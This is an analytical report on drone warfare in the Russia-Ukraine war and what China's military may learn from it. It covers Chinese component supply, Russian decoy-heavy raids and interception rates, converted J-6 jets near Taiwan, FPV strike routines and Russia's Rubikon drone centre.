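Chinese companies supply both armies, although China's foreign ministry opposes the military use of civilian drones. The ministry calls its approach to military exports "prudent and responsible" and has urged all sides to find a political settlement. Russia seems to find it easier than Ukraine to buy from Chinese companies. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told an interviewer that China was "slightly on Russia's side", by which he meant that it was more willing to help Russia, not that it supplied weapons directly.

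Between 2023 and 2024, 97 Chinese suppliers exported at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers, according to the Snake Island Institute. Tollast reports that China's direct drone shipments to Russia over six months were worth 72 times as much as those to Ukraine. The paper dates this to early 2024, but the article it cites appeared in September 2023, so the figure is probably from early 2023. It also excludes the many drones that reached Ukraine through other countries. Ukraine's prime minister claimed in October 2023 that his country was buying 60% of DJI's production.

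It is hard to tell how much of Russia's advantage comes from Chinese policy and how much from money. Chinese officials reportedly pressed companies to restrict sales to Ukraine, and China's foreign minister reportedly told the EU that Beijing "cannot afford a Russian defeat". But a seller who takes the highest bid would also favour Russia. If Beijing wanted to stop parts from reaching Ukraine altogether, it has not managed to. In late October 2025 a Ukrainian industry figure told the German broadcaster ntv that China had closed the supply routes through Poland and the Baltic states, according to Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route*. A year later, Kullab found that Chinese parts were very likely still arriving through Poland.

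### What China learns in return

Sales data is the best-supported of the possible ways China learns about the war. Chinese manufacturers know which motors and cameras sell, in what numbers, how suddenly demand changes, and who some of their customers are. One Ukrainian company had heard from others in the industry that their orders at certain Chinese production lines had to wait behind large Russian ones. Sales through brokers are less informative, because the manufacturer may know the buyer only as a Polish trading company. The PLA could presumably get these sales records if it asked, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

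Complete drones could in principle also send combat data back to China. Snake Island Institute warns that DJI's closed software may transmit data its users would rather keep private. But both armies have heavily modified that software, and a warning about what it might do is weak evidence that China has collected combat data this way.

Chinese suppliers almost certainly get some feedback from customers, since buyers complain about faulty parts, but there is less evidence that this has improved the parts. A European drone executive told Tollast that some Chinese producers used to replace faulty parts instead of testing each batch, and that this changed in Ukraine, where huge volumes created a "tight feedback loop". The executive was anonymous, no other source is cited for the claim, and it isn't clear whether he or she meant Chinese suppliers or Ukrainian assemblers. The loop may also be slow.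 An analyst told Kullab that Ukrainian companies can redesign their own components within days, while changes can take months to pass through foreign supply chains.

Joint work with Russian makers is better documented. Since 2023, Russia has been trying to domestically produce the EVO Max 4T, a drone from the Chinese company Autel. Bloomberg has reported on documents that link Chinese suppliers to Russian drone production. Most known transfers go from China to Russia and consist of designs, components and machinery. Engineers who help set up a production line would probably hear how the drones perform at the front, but this is an inference.

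Contact between the Russian and Chinese militaries is the most direct route, but it has the least public evidence behind it. The two militaries hold regular joint exercises, so their officers have opportunities to talk. Tollast describes cooperation between companies in some detail but gives no example of the armed forces exchanging combat data.

The PLA may benefit even without a deliberate transfer. If a Chinese factory improves a motor or a night camera for Russian customers, the PLA can buy the same product. To learn how Russian soldiers use it, PLA officers would still need exercises, conversations or published accounts of the war.

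### Parts as a measure of capacity

The parts trade makes it look easier for China to produce a million attack drones a year. The plant that Yakovenko tried to secure made enough motors for about 25,000 quadcopters a month. Three or four plants of that size could supply the motors for a million drones a year.

China's control of parts also affects how many drones its opponents can build. In 2025 three leading American manufacturers were together making about 48,000 small multirotor drones a year, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000 tactical drones. The United States and Taiwan are both trying to build drones without Chinese components, and Tollast reports that Taiwanese firms can pay up to ten times as much for non-Chinese video transmission chips as for Chinese ones. American factories were expected to meet only about 10% of the country's demand for neodymium magnets in 2025. In a war over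 Taiwan, China could stop selling magnets and battery cells to both, and they would have to rely on stockpiles and other suppliers while trying to expand production.

This leverage gets weaker each time China uses it. About 77% of the companies in the Ukrainian survey planned to phase out Chinese components, and the restrictions since 2023 have given them a strong reason to do so faster. European carmakers have stockpiled parts that depend on rare-earth magnets, and new magnet plants are opening in Europe and the United States. China will probably dominate the supply of motors and thermal cameras for several more years, because mines, refineries and sensor factories take far longer to build than drone workshops.

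## Mass raids with decoys and China's converted J-6 jets

Russia uses some of the Chinese parts it receives in the Geran drones it launches at Ukrainian cities. *Drone Saturation* (2025), a brief by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Chinese engines and jam-resistant antennas among these parts. Russia launches the drones almost every night, along with decoys and sometimes missiles. These raids are probably more relevant to the PLA's plans for the start of a war than the fighting along the front is, because drones of this type could cross the Taiwan Strait.

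### How Russia combines drones, decoys and missiles

The weapons in a large raid fly at very different speeds. A Geran-2 has a top speed of about 185 km/h, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), so it needs at least 2 hours 40 minutes to reach a city 500 km away. The jet-powered Geran-4 can get there in an hour and a ballistic missile in minutes.

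Russia tries to make its drones and missiles reach the same city at once, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026), so it has to launch the slower drones first. The drones come from at least seven launch areas between Oryol in the north and Crimea in the south. By the time the missiles appear, gun crews may have been shooting for hours, and radar screens may show hundreds of drones.

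A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000–3,000. Estimates for an armed Geran range from $20,000 to $70,000, which includes the $35,000 used earlier. Some decoys carry a small explosive charge or a camera, so defenders can't safely ignore all of them.

Russia has carried out four or five raids of more than 400 drones each in most months since summer 2025, according to Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). These raids usually include missiles too. Anokhin thinks the drones' main purpose is to exhaust the air defences so that more of the expensive missiles get through. British military intelligence also thinks the drones help missiles survive, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026).

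Neither gives a figure for how many missiles got through because of the drones. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in April. It mainly blames a shortage of missiles for Patriot, an American air-defence system, after heavy use in the war with Iran. Frontliner reports that the manufacturer makes at most 52 of these missiles a month, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles. Ukraine would probably be short of Patriot missiles even if Russia stopped launching drones.

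### Launches, decoys and interception rates

Russia launched about 130 Shahed-type drones a week before September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. The number kept rising until May 2026, with some dips, then fell over the summer as Russia moved to jets.

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,629 | 97% |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 89% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% |
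| May 2026 | 7,503 | About 95% at its peak |
| November 2026, nights only | 6,421 | 82% |

The 2025 figures are from Anokhin. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted the launches for May, including a wave of 892 drones on the 13th, and Kyiv Independent reported the peak interception rate. Frontliner's count for May is higher, about 8,150. The November figures are from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), which compiles data from Ukraine's air force.

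"Stopped" generally means that the defenders shot a drone down or jammed it. Anokhin's table seems to also count a decoy that ran out of fuel over a field as an interception, because its hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches in every month. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives a slightly lower rate for December, 80.2%.

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have a reason to make their air defences look good. But they have also published embarrassing figures. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine intercepted only about 55% of the jet drones Russia launched in September 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

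Decoys made up about 40% of Russia's drone launches in the last quarter of 2025. In April 2026 the share was 34%, going by the launch figures in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The share is usually higher in big raids. On the night of 5 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, only 300 of them armed.

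Russia's largest drone raids in December 2025 had some of the lowest hit rates. They should have had the highest if large numbers overwhelmed the defence. On the night of 26 December Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them armed, and scored 25 hits, while in some raids with 100–200 drones, 40–50% of all the drones hit something. This doesn't mean that adding drones makes a raid less effective. Smaller raids often target places near the front or the border, where the flight is short and defenders have little time to react. Large raids fly deep into Ukraine and contain more decoys, which lower the hit rate because they mostly can't hit anything. But it is hard to argue from these figures that Russia routinely launches more drones than Ukraine can engage.

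### The arithmetic of decoys

Suppose 60 armed drones approach a city that has 60 interceptors, and each interceptor destroys its target 90% of the time. The defenders send one interceptor at each drone. They shoot down 54, and 6 get through.

If the attacker adds 60 decoys that look the same as the armed drones, the defenders have 120 targets but still only 60 interceptors. On average, they send 30 at armed drones and 30 at decoys. They shoot down 27 armed drones, and 33 get through.

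More generally, suppose *A* armed drones and *D* decoys meet *I* interceptors, each with a probability *p* of destroying its target. If there are no more interceptors than targets, and the defenders never send two at the same one, the expected number of armed drones that get through is:

*A* × (1 − *pI* / (*A* + *D*))

The 60 decoys cost $150,000 at $2,500 each. Without them, the attacker would need 87 armed drones instead of 60 to get 33 through. The extra 27 would cost $945,000 at $35,000 each, about six times as much as the decoys.

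If the defenders could sort armed drones from decoys perfectly, they would ignore the decoys, and again only 6 armed drones would get through. If they identified each drone correctly 80% of the time, they would treat 48 armed drones and 12 decoys as armed, which is exactly 60 targets for their 60 interceptors. They would shoot down about 43 of the 48 armed drones. The other 5 would get through, along with the 12 they mistook for decoys. That total of 17 is roughly half the number that would get through without sorting.

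Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air defences can't tell decoys from armed drones. But since September 2025 official sources have published the approximate number of armed drones in each raid, so someone can evidently tell them apart, perhaps only from the wreckage. An interceptor's pilot might also recognise a decoy on camera at close range and switch to another target if enough battery is left. Russia arms some of its decoys, which makes it riskier to ignore them.

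The raid of 26 December looks much more like the case with enough interceptors. About 8% of the armed drones hit, compared with 10% that got through in the example without decoys and 55% in the example with them. Russia's decoys used up Ukrainian ammunition that night, but most of the armed drones still didn't get through.

### How Ukraine made interception cheaper

A Patriot missile costs up to $4 million, according to Komersant's *Air defense effectiveness is declining*. Ukraine has therefore built a layered defence and tries to use the cheapest weapon that will work.

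Ukraine uses tens of thousands of microphones on the ground to pick up the sound of drone engines. Software called DELTA helps commanders track the attack and decide who should respond. Jamming stations try to throw the drones off course, and mobile teams shoot at them with guns. Propeller planes, helicopters and fighter jets go after others. Ukraine saves its best missiles mainly for shooting down Russian missiles, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

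Interceptor drones did the most to reduce the cost of shooting down drones. A typical one, the Sting, costs about $2,300, less than a tenth of the price of a Geran-2. As Ukraine used more interceptors, its interception rate for all drones rose from about 80% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry also credited new air-defence systems, and the air force's spokesman mentioned better-equipped mobile teams.

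Russia responded mainly by building faster drones. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 jets a month by August 2026. These can fly at 500–600 km/h, too fast for most interceptor drones. Jets cost more and take longer to build, so total launches fell from 7,503 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July.

The Gerbera decoys also no longer provide much cover for Russia's fastest armed drones, because a radar can distinguish a jet at 500 km/h from a propeller-driven Gerbera by speed alone. Owl Insight thinks that Russia used few Parodiya decoys in November, and this may be one reason why.

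Ukraine partly recovered within three months. It put its first jet-powered interceptor into service on 21 August. By October it was stopping a larger share of the jets, although disruptions to the satellite internet service Starlink threatened this progress, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). Ukrainian forces intercepted 2,688 jet drones that month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

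From 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 77% of the 1,126 jets Russia launched and 91% of the slower drones, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Jets made up almost 60% of that week's launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got past the defenders. At that rate, Russia would launch about 4,800 jets in a month, well below the 6,500 that Ukraine's prime minister had warned of for November.

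### What Chinese writers say about saturation and cost

PLA experts are studying how to use large numbers of drones to provoke air defences into reacting and wear them down, according to *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026), a paper from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. A radar that switches on to track a drone gives away its position, and a battery that fires at one has fewer missiles left. Anokhin explains Russia's large raids in a similar way. Aita summarises an earlier article and doesn't quote the Chinese texts, so it isn't clear how many PLA writers hold this view.

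Chinese military writers seem less convinced that drones make war cheap. A commentary in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, argued in March 2026 that unmanned warfare doesn't necessarily reduce the material cost of war, and cited American drones that cost millions of dollars each. Another commentary praised Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation, without mentioning that it relies on low-cost drones. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that the PLA plays down low cost because it had invested in AI and sophisticated drones before 2022. A few newspaper commentaries can't establish what PLA planners believe, but these don't suggest that the PLA sees the value of $2,500 decoys as the war's main lesson.

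The institute expects China to use large groups of drones much as Russia does. The drones would overload air defences in Taiwan or at American bases, while the PLA's large stock of precision missiles would do most of the damage. China would be better placed than Russia to do this if it can fire many more missiles alongside its drones.

### Training against waves of drones

On 4 January 2026, Chinese state television showed a PLA Navy unit practising against mass drone attacks at the start of its training year. An opposing force flew several attack drones at maritime targets at very low altitude, and the defenders used missiles and other weapons on their ships. The broadcast described an attack in multiple waves, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. They consider it most significant that drone warfare, which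 used to appear only in one-off exercises, is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements.

The unit in the broadcast was mainly practising how to survive such an attack. The PLA would need this skill in a war over Taiwan, because its landing ships would be obvious targets for Taiwanese drones. The drill doesn't show that those ships could cope with a saturation attack, in which there are more drones than the defenders can engage. Morris and colleagues report only that the opposing force sent "multiple" drones.

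China is also working on defences that don't use missiles. The state-owned arms maker NORINCO says its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000 can disable small drones with high-power microwaves up to 3 km away. A weapon like this could hit both decoys and armed drones without using up ammunition, so decoys would help an attacker much less. But its short range leaves little time to respond, since a Geran-2 covers 3 km in about a minute and a Geran-4 in about 22 seconds.

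### The converted J-6s

The J-6 is a Chinese fighter based on the Soviet MiG-19, a 1950s design. Satellite images in a report by the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, show rows of what appear to be J-6s at six air bases near the Taiwan Strait, according to a Reuters story carried in Aaj TV's *China stations jets-turned-drones at bases near Taiwan Strait, report says* (2026). J. Michael Dahm, who compiled the Mitchell report, estimates that China has turned more than 500 old fighters into drones and stationed at least 200 of them at these bases.

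From above, a converted J-6 looks much like an ordinary one, so identifying the jets as drones requires other evidence. China displayed a converted J-6 at the Changchun air show in September 2025. According to the information board, engineers had removed the cannons and added an automatic flight control system and terrain-matching navigation, and the aircraft was suitable for attack or for use as a training target. Some of the 500 may be targets, but targets wouldn't need to be at front-line bases.

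Aita makes a similar argument. Old jets that Aita takes to be J-6s were parked beside modern J-16s at Longtian, a base on the Fujian coast, which is an odd use of space if the old jets are only in storage. Many more J-6s stand at an inland airfield in Henan province, which could be supplying the coast. Aita calls this a hypothesis, and the paper wrongly describes the old jets at Longtian as single-engined, while the J-6 has two engines. Dahm's estimate is better evidence, though it is still one analyst's reading of commercial satellite images.

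A J-6 used as a weapon would work like a large cruise missile. It can carry 500 kg and reach about 1,490 km/h, according to the Mitchell Institute's *J-6 Technical Data*. That is ten times the payload Jensen and Atalan give for the Garpiya-3, a long-range drone that China reportedly makes for Russia. Even at 900 km/h, a J-6 would cross the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait in about nine minutes, compared with 42 minutes for a Geran-2.

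The J-6 has a combat range of about 680 km, which probably leaves enough fuel for the return flight. On a one-way flight it could go further, perhaps as far as the American bases on Okinawa, roughly 800 km from the Fujian coast. Terrain matching, which compares the ground below with a stored map, would still work if satellite signals were jammed. It doesn't work over open sea, but Taiwan's mountains would provide many features to match.

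A J-6 could also be a very good decoy, even without a warhead. It is as big and fast as a piloted fighter because it used to be one, so a radar operator couldn't dismiss it as a Gerbera. If the PLA armed half of its J-6s, Taiwan would still have to treat all of them as armed, as with the 120 drones in the example. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the jets' main purpose is to exhaust Taiwan's air defences in the first wave of an attack.

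China had this idea long before the war in Ukraine. The converted J-6 first flew in 1995. In 2016 a headline on the Chinese site Sina put the number in the PLA's hands at 300 and dismissed a rumour of 3,000. A display at the 2018 Zhuhai air show presented plans to convert several kinds of old jet, according to The Aviationist's *China’s Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025). At most, the war has given the PLA more reason to keep these aircraft and put them near Taiwan.

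The J-6s are also poor evidence that the PLA is building swarms, although the Institute for the Study of War lists them among signs of the PLA's interest in swarm technology. Automatic flight control keeps a single aircraft on course, and nothing on the Changchun board suggests that the jets coordinate with one another.

### Whether cheap interceptors defeat the tactic

Mass raids are much less attractive if stopping a drone costs less than sending it. In the example, the defenders could offset the 60 decoys by buying 60 more interceptors at $2,300 each. These would cost $138,000, slightly less than the decoys, while 60 Patriots at $4 million each would cost $240 million. The defender's advantage is larger against armed Gerans, since Ukraine could use five interceptors, worth $11,500 in total, on one $35,000 Geran and still spend less than the Geran cost.

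This is a strong objection to saturation with slow drones, and the interception rates of spring 2026 support it. But interceptor drones have a short range, so the defender has to keep them and trained crews near every city the attacker might choose. Matching 60 decoys therefore costs several times $138,000, though still far less than it would with Patriots.

The J-6's speed is the other problem. Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, told Reuters that Ukraine's small interceptors would be ineffective against a J-6, which would need "a proper, expensive missile". Ukraine's new jet interceptors are also too slow, since they reach about 600 km/h and a J-6 can fly more than twice as fast. If Taiwan fired one Patriot missile at each of 200 J-6s, it would use almost four months of the manufacturer's output. In practice it would use fewer Patriots, because it also has fighters and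 other missiles.

But China's entire J-6 fleet, estimated at 500, is much smaller than the wave of 892 drones that Russia launched in May 2026. Once the J-6s were gone, the PLA would have to continue with newer drones and missiles, and cheap interceptors would be useful against any slow ones.

Taiwan would need to have those interceptors before the war started. Russia launched 28 Shaheds at Kyiv in its first mass raid on the city with these drones in October 2022, and Ukraine had more than three years after that to reach its best interception rates. In March 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry presented plans to buy new counter-drone systems quickly.

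The J-6s would be easiest to destroy on the ground, and the bases closest to Taiwan are within reach of a counter-attack. Dahm therefore expects the PLA to launch all the J-6s in the first hours of a war, which would leave Taiwan very little time to hit them on the ground.

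## Scout drones and first-person-view attack drones at the front

Small drones cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. Chinese state television has shown troops practising with first-person-view drones since at least 2025, but there is little public evidence that the PLA has trained or equipped units to use them on a scale close to Russia's or Ukraine's.

### From sighting to strike

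A typical Ukrainian strike goes like this:

1. A scout crew sees a vehicle or some soldiers on its live video and marks the position.
2. The crew enters the position in Delta, the software Ukraine also uses against Geran raids. Delta puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one platform, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*.
3. A commander picks a weapon. An FPV drone suits a single vehicle or a few soldiers, particularly if they are moving. Artillery can usually hit sooner.
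4. The FPV pilot flies to the position and looks for the target through the drone's own camera while the scout keeps watching. If artillery fires instead, the scout crew sees where the shells land and corrects the aim.
5. The scout films the result. Delta keeps a record, so another crew is less likely to attack the same wreck.

The Delta software has reportedly cut the time from sighting to strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The New Voice of Ukraine applies these figures to drone strikes, but they come from one officer talking about artillery. That officer, a battalion chief of staff, said in the New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* that it once took at least 20 minutes from the report of a position to the first rounds. An FPV drone would often be slower than artillery. Unless it is already in the air, it needs six minutes to fly 10 km at 100 km/h, regardless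 of the software.

Delta can detect enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323*. Most of the remaining minutes probably go to checking the target, choosing a weapon and getting it there.

Some Russian teams fly both scout and attack drones, so they don't have to ask another unit for a strike. In Rubikon, Russia's elite drone centre, a seven-person team includes pilots for both the scout drone and the loitering weapon, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

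Russia also divides the front by depth. *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes how Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army split 32 km of front into 18 sectors in summer 2025. Some crews attacked anything within 5 km of the Ukrainian line. Others attacked supply routes 5 to 10 km behind it, with a daily allotment of 560 drones, 111 of them fibre-optic. Rubikon was responsible for all targets beyond 10 km.

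The larger force that army belonged to, the Center Group, adopted the system and capped its use of FPV drones at 4,000 a day.

### The share of casualties

Most estimates put drones' share of casualties between 70% and 80%. *Game of drones*, an October 2025 commentary from the Polish think tank OSW, gives that range for Russians killed and wounded, citing a March 2025 New York Times article. In May 2026, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* gave about 80% for all battlefield casualties. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or badly wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, or 71%, to drones, according to Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

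Other Ukrainian figures imply that drones cause a higher share of casualties. The defence ministry counted 302,000 drone casualties between January and late October, or about 30,000 a month. For April, the defence minister gave a figure of 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded by all weapons. If April's drone casualties matched the monthly average, drones caused about 87% of that total. Either the share varies a lot from month to month, or Ukrainian officials don't all count in the same way.

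The ministry says units record every drone hit on video in Delta and that Brave1, a state defence-technology body, verifies the hits. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment. This makes the records unusually detailed, but it also gives units a reason to claim as many hits as possible. An FPV drone films its own attack almost to the end, while a mine's effects may go unseen, so drones could be getting slightly too much credit.

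Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until earlier this year, said in September that drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This is compatible with drones causing 70–80% of casualties, because a single shell or bomb can injure many people, while an FPV drone often attacks one or two.

Drones do much worse in bad weather. On 13 November 2026, when Russia attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 hits on Russian troops, 36% fewer than the 688 they counted the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Fog also affects artillery crews who rely on scout drones to aim.

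Casualty figures don't show how drones affect movement, because a tank that never reaches the front doesn't appear in any count of drone hits. In September, a Ukrainian military spokesman said Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, Rushton reported.

### Getting past jammers

OSW estimates that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, and that jamming neutralised up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024. If a $400 drone succeeds 20–40% of the time, each destroyed target costs $1,000–2,000 in drones, which is still very little to spend on destroying a vehicle.

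Changing frequency is the cheapest way around a jammer, since a radio-controlled FPV drone costs as little as $350, but it works only until the enemy finds the new frequency. The frequency of Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone with wings, is harder to find because the drone receives commands without sending any flight data back. A Ukrainian radio specialist told his followers in March 2026 that jamming crews therefore can't tell which frequency to block, according to The Insider. Even without jamming, radio-controlled drones can lose the signal when they fly low or behind a hill.

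Fibre-optic cable solves both problems, but the price of a 50 km spool had risen from around $300 to about $2,500 by May 2026. Both armies buy most of their cable from China. Suppose jamming stops three out of four radio drones. An army then has to send four $350 drones, at a total cost of $1,400, to get one through. With a $300 spool, a fibre-optic drone costs roughly $650, less than half as much. With a $2,500 spool, it costs about $2,850, twice as much as the four radio drones. It can still be worth buying for targets that radio drones can't reach, such as the inside of a bunker, and crews closer to the front can use shorter, cheaper spools.

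Fibre-optic drones need bigger batteries, carry less explosive and turn less sharply because of their heavy spools. FPV drones have grown from 7-inch models in 2022 to 13-inch ones in 2024 and 2025, partly because they carry more equipment, according to Kateryna Bondar's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (CSIS, 2025).

Russia benefited most from fibre-optic drones at first. It brought them to the front in summer 2024 and had large numbers by early 2025, when they helped it push Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Later that year, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian official said that Russian FPV drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, could hit traffic on every road into Pokrovsk, Myrnohrad and Kostyantynivka.

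Ukraine had tried fibre-optic drones in 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Its army received the first of its new fibre-optic drones only in April 2025, months after Russia had begun using them in large numbers. During those months, the older fibre-optic technology was more useful than AI guidance, which wasn't ready.

AI guidance for the last few hundred metres needs a computer chip on the drone, sometimes sold together with a camera. It can be much cheaper than a long cable, since even the $500 Vyriy 15 drone includes it. But the pilot still needs a working link until the drone has locked on to a target, and cheap cameras often give the software a poor picture. In October 2025, OSW judged that the software couldn't yet reliably steer a drone into the weak spot on a tank.

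More expensive drones have since flown farther. By May 2026, Ukrainian crews were using the $5,000 Hornet, which can engage targets semi-autonomously, to hunt supply vehicles up to 160 km behind the front. One Hornet costs about as much as 14 radio-controlled FPV drones.

A drone that gets past the jammers may still be stopped by physical defences or gunfire. Russian vehicles and positions have netting, bar armour and padding, and Russian infantry learn to shoot at drones during their short basic training, according to a RUSI report summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*. Attackers sometimes send two drones to get through the netting. In the Zaporizhzhia region, a Russian quadcopter broke the mesh around a Ukrainian tank with a grenade, and another drone struck through the gap.

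### Chinese training and purchases

Chinese state media covered that two-drone attack, and Chinese military writers have followed FPV drones closely, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* documents. In 2024, a Chinese tank magazine ran an article on FPV drones as anti-tank weapons. Other researchers described how drones shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. *PLA Daily* reported that a Russian fibre-optic drone had destroyed an American-made Abrams tank in Kursk.

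A social media video from April 2024 showed a Chinese unit training with small FPV drones, including what appeared to be a DJI Avata, a consumer model (DroneXL, 2024). The next month, state television showed PLA soldiers practising defence against FPV drones (Parken and Rogoway, *Chinese Soldiers Train To Fend Off FPV Drones*).

By April 2025, Chinese troops had copied the newer Ukrainian and Russian methods. State television showed a brigade of the PLA's 71st Group Army with fibre-optic FPV drones, according to The Star's *China's military rapidly expands use of low-cost AI-powered drones in 'phased leap'* (2025). Global Times' *Chinese People's Armed Police train with FPV drones* (2025) reports that in the same month a unit in Yunnan province flew an FPV drone through a window into a simulated target and displayed fibre-optic and AI guidance.

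The Yunnan unit belongs to the People's Armed Police, an internal-security force separate from the PLA. Militarnyi's *China's military is training with fiber-optic drones and homing systems* describes very similar training in Yunnan, in which Mavics scouted for FPV drones, but attributes it to the PLA. It is probably describing the same broadcast. If so, the clearest Chinese example of the scout-and-strike routine comes from the People's Armed Police rather than the PLA.

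More recent official footage shows parts of the routine in PLA units. In June 2026, drones guided an army brigade's helicopters to their targets and checked the damage, according to China Military Online's *PLA Army helicopters in live-fire shooting training* (2026). *When Drones Swoop* (2026), also from China Military Online, shows army drones finding and attacking a sea drone in August. Neither caption gives the number of drones involved or the time the strike took, and nobody seems to have been jamming the drones.

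These drills show that some units have FPV drones and know how to fly them. The Asia Society found that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training, which suggests that the practice is spreading but doesn't mean that every company has drones. In November 2026, brigades were still experimenting with ways to protect infantry from drones, and analysts warned that the brigades were duplicating one another's work, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

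There is even less evidence about purchases. Defense One's *How China is adopting battlefield lessons from Ukraine* reports that the PLA Air Force announced a national competition in late 2024 to design ultra-cheap drones, but a competition may produce useful designs without leading to an order. The Poly Technologies order for almost a million drones remains unconfirmed. OSW estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month, so a million would supply about 33 brigades for a year.

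The PLA may also find it hard to match the speed of Ukrainian strikes, because software that finds a target in seconds saves little time if a battalion then waits ten minutes for permission to fire. In November 2026, *PLA Daily* writers cited Delta and argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let frontline officers decide for themselves.

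### Rubikon and what *PLA Daily* left out

Russia created Rubikon in August 2024 because its drone units shared lessons unevenly and some depended on volunteers for funding. Rubikon develops drones, trains crews from other units, works out tactics and fights. Its detachments get equipment directly from manufacturers and report back to them, which speeds up improvements. The detachments mainly attack Ukrainian drone crews and supplies, further behind the front than ordinary units can reach.

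*PLA Daily* published several commentaries on foreign drone forces on 12 March 2026. One called their growth an "inevitable trend". Another praised Rubikon's record in battle and the "cyclical interaction" between its frontline units and the people who decide what to develop. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that the PLA may be considering a similar organisation, even though the second commentary did not mention Rubikon's cheap drones.

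Rubikon mostly flies those drones. According to *Inside Rubicon*, a full-strength detachment has 474 people and 62 flying crews. Of these crews, 46 fly FPV drones, some four-rotor and some fixed-wing. The other 16 fly scout drones, and half of those crews also operate a loitering weapon.

Drone teams like these often use 10–15 munitions a day, so a detachment could in theory launch more than 400, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*. Launching 400 drones a day would cost $160,000 at $400 each, or $2 million if each cost as much as a Hornet. A Chinese equivalent of Rubikon that used sophisticated drones would therefore have to launch far fewer of them or cost far more to run.

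The PLA may have understood the point despite the omission. Another commentary published that day briefly acknowledged cheap drones in Ukraine, and Chinese analysts had already written about their low cost. *Chinese Military Drones and Appreciated Employment in Western Theatre Command* (Narang, 2025) describes the PLA as wanting a balance between advanced and low-cost drones, with FPV drones as the typical cheap kind. But an officer who knew Rubikon only from the *PLA Daily* article would learn about its organisation and not the drone supply it depends on.

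A unit modeled on Rubikon might have the same problems. Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, partly by taking crews from ordinary brigades, which weakened those brigades. It also lowered its entry standards. Rubikon claims to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces*. Even if this is true, the increase did not prevent Russia's advance from largely stalling by May.

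### Pilots and dedicated units

Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026. But a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that a four-month drive to recruit students reached only 16% of its target.

Ukraine began forming drone companies inside its brigades in early 2023 and made drone forces a separate branch of the military in June 2024. By October 2025 it had created more than 60 drone formations, from small units to regiments. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front, a job that used to take dozens of soldiers in trenches.

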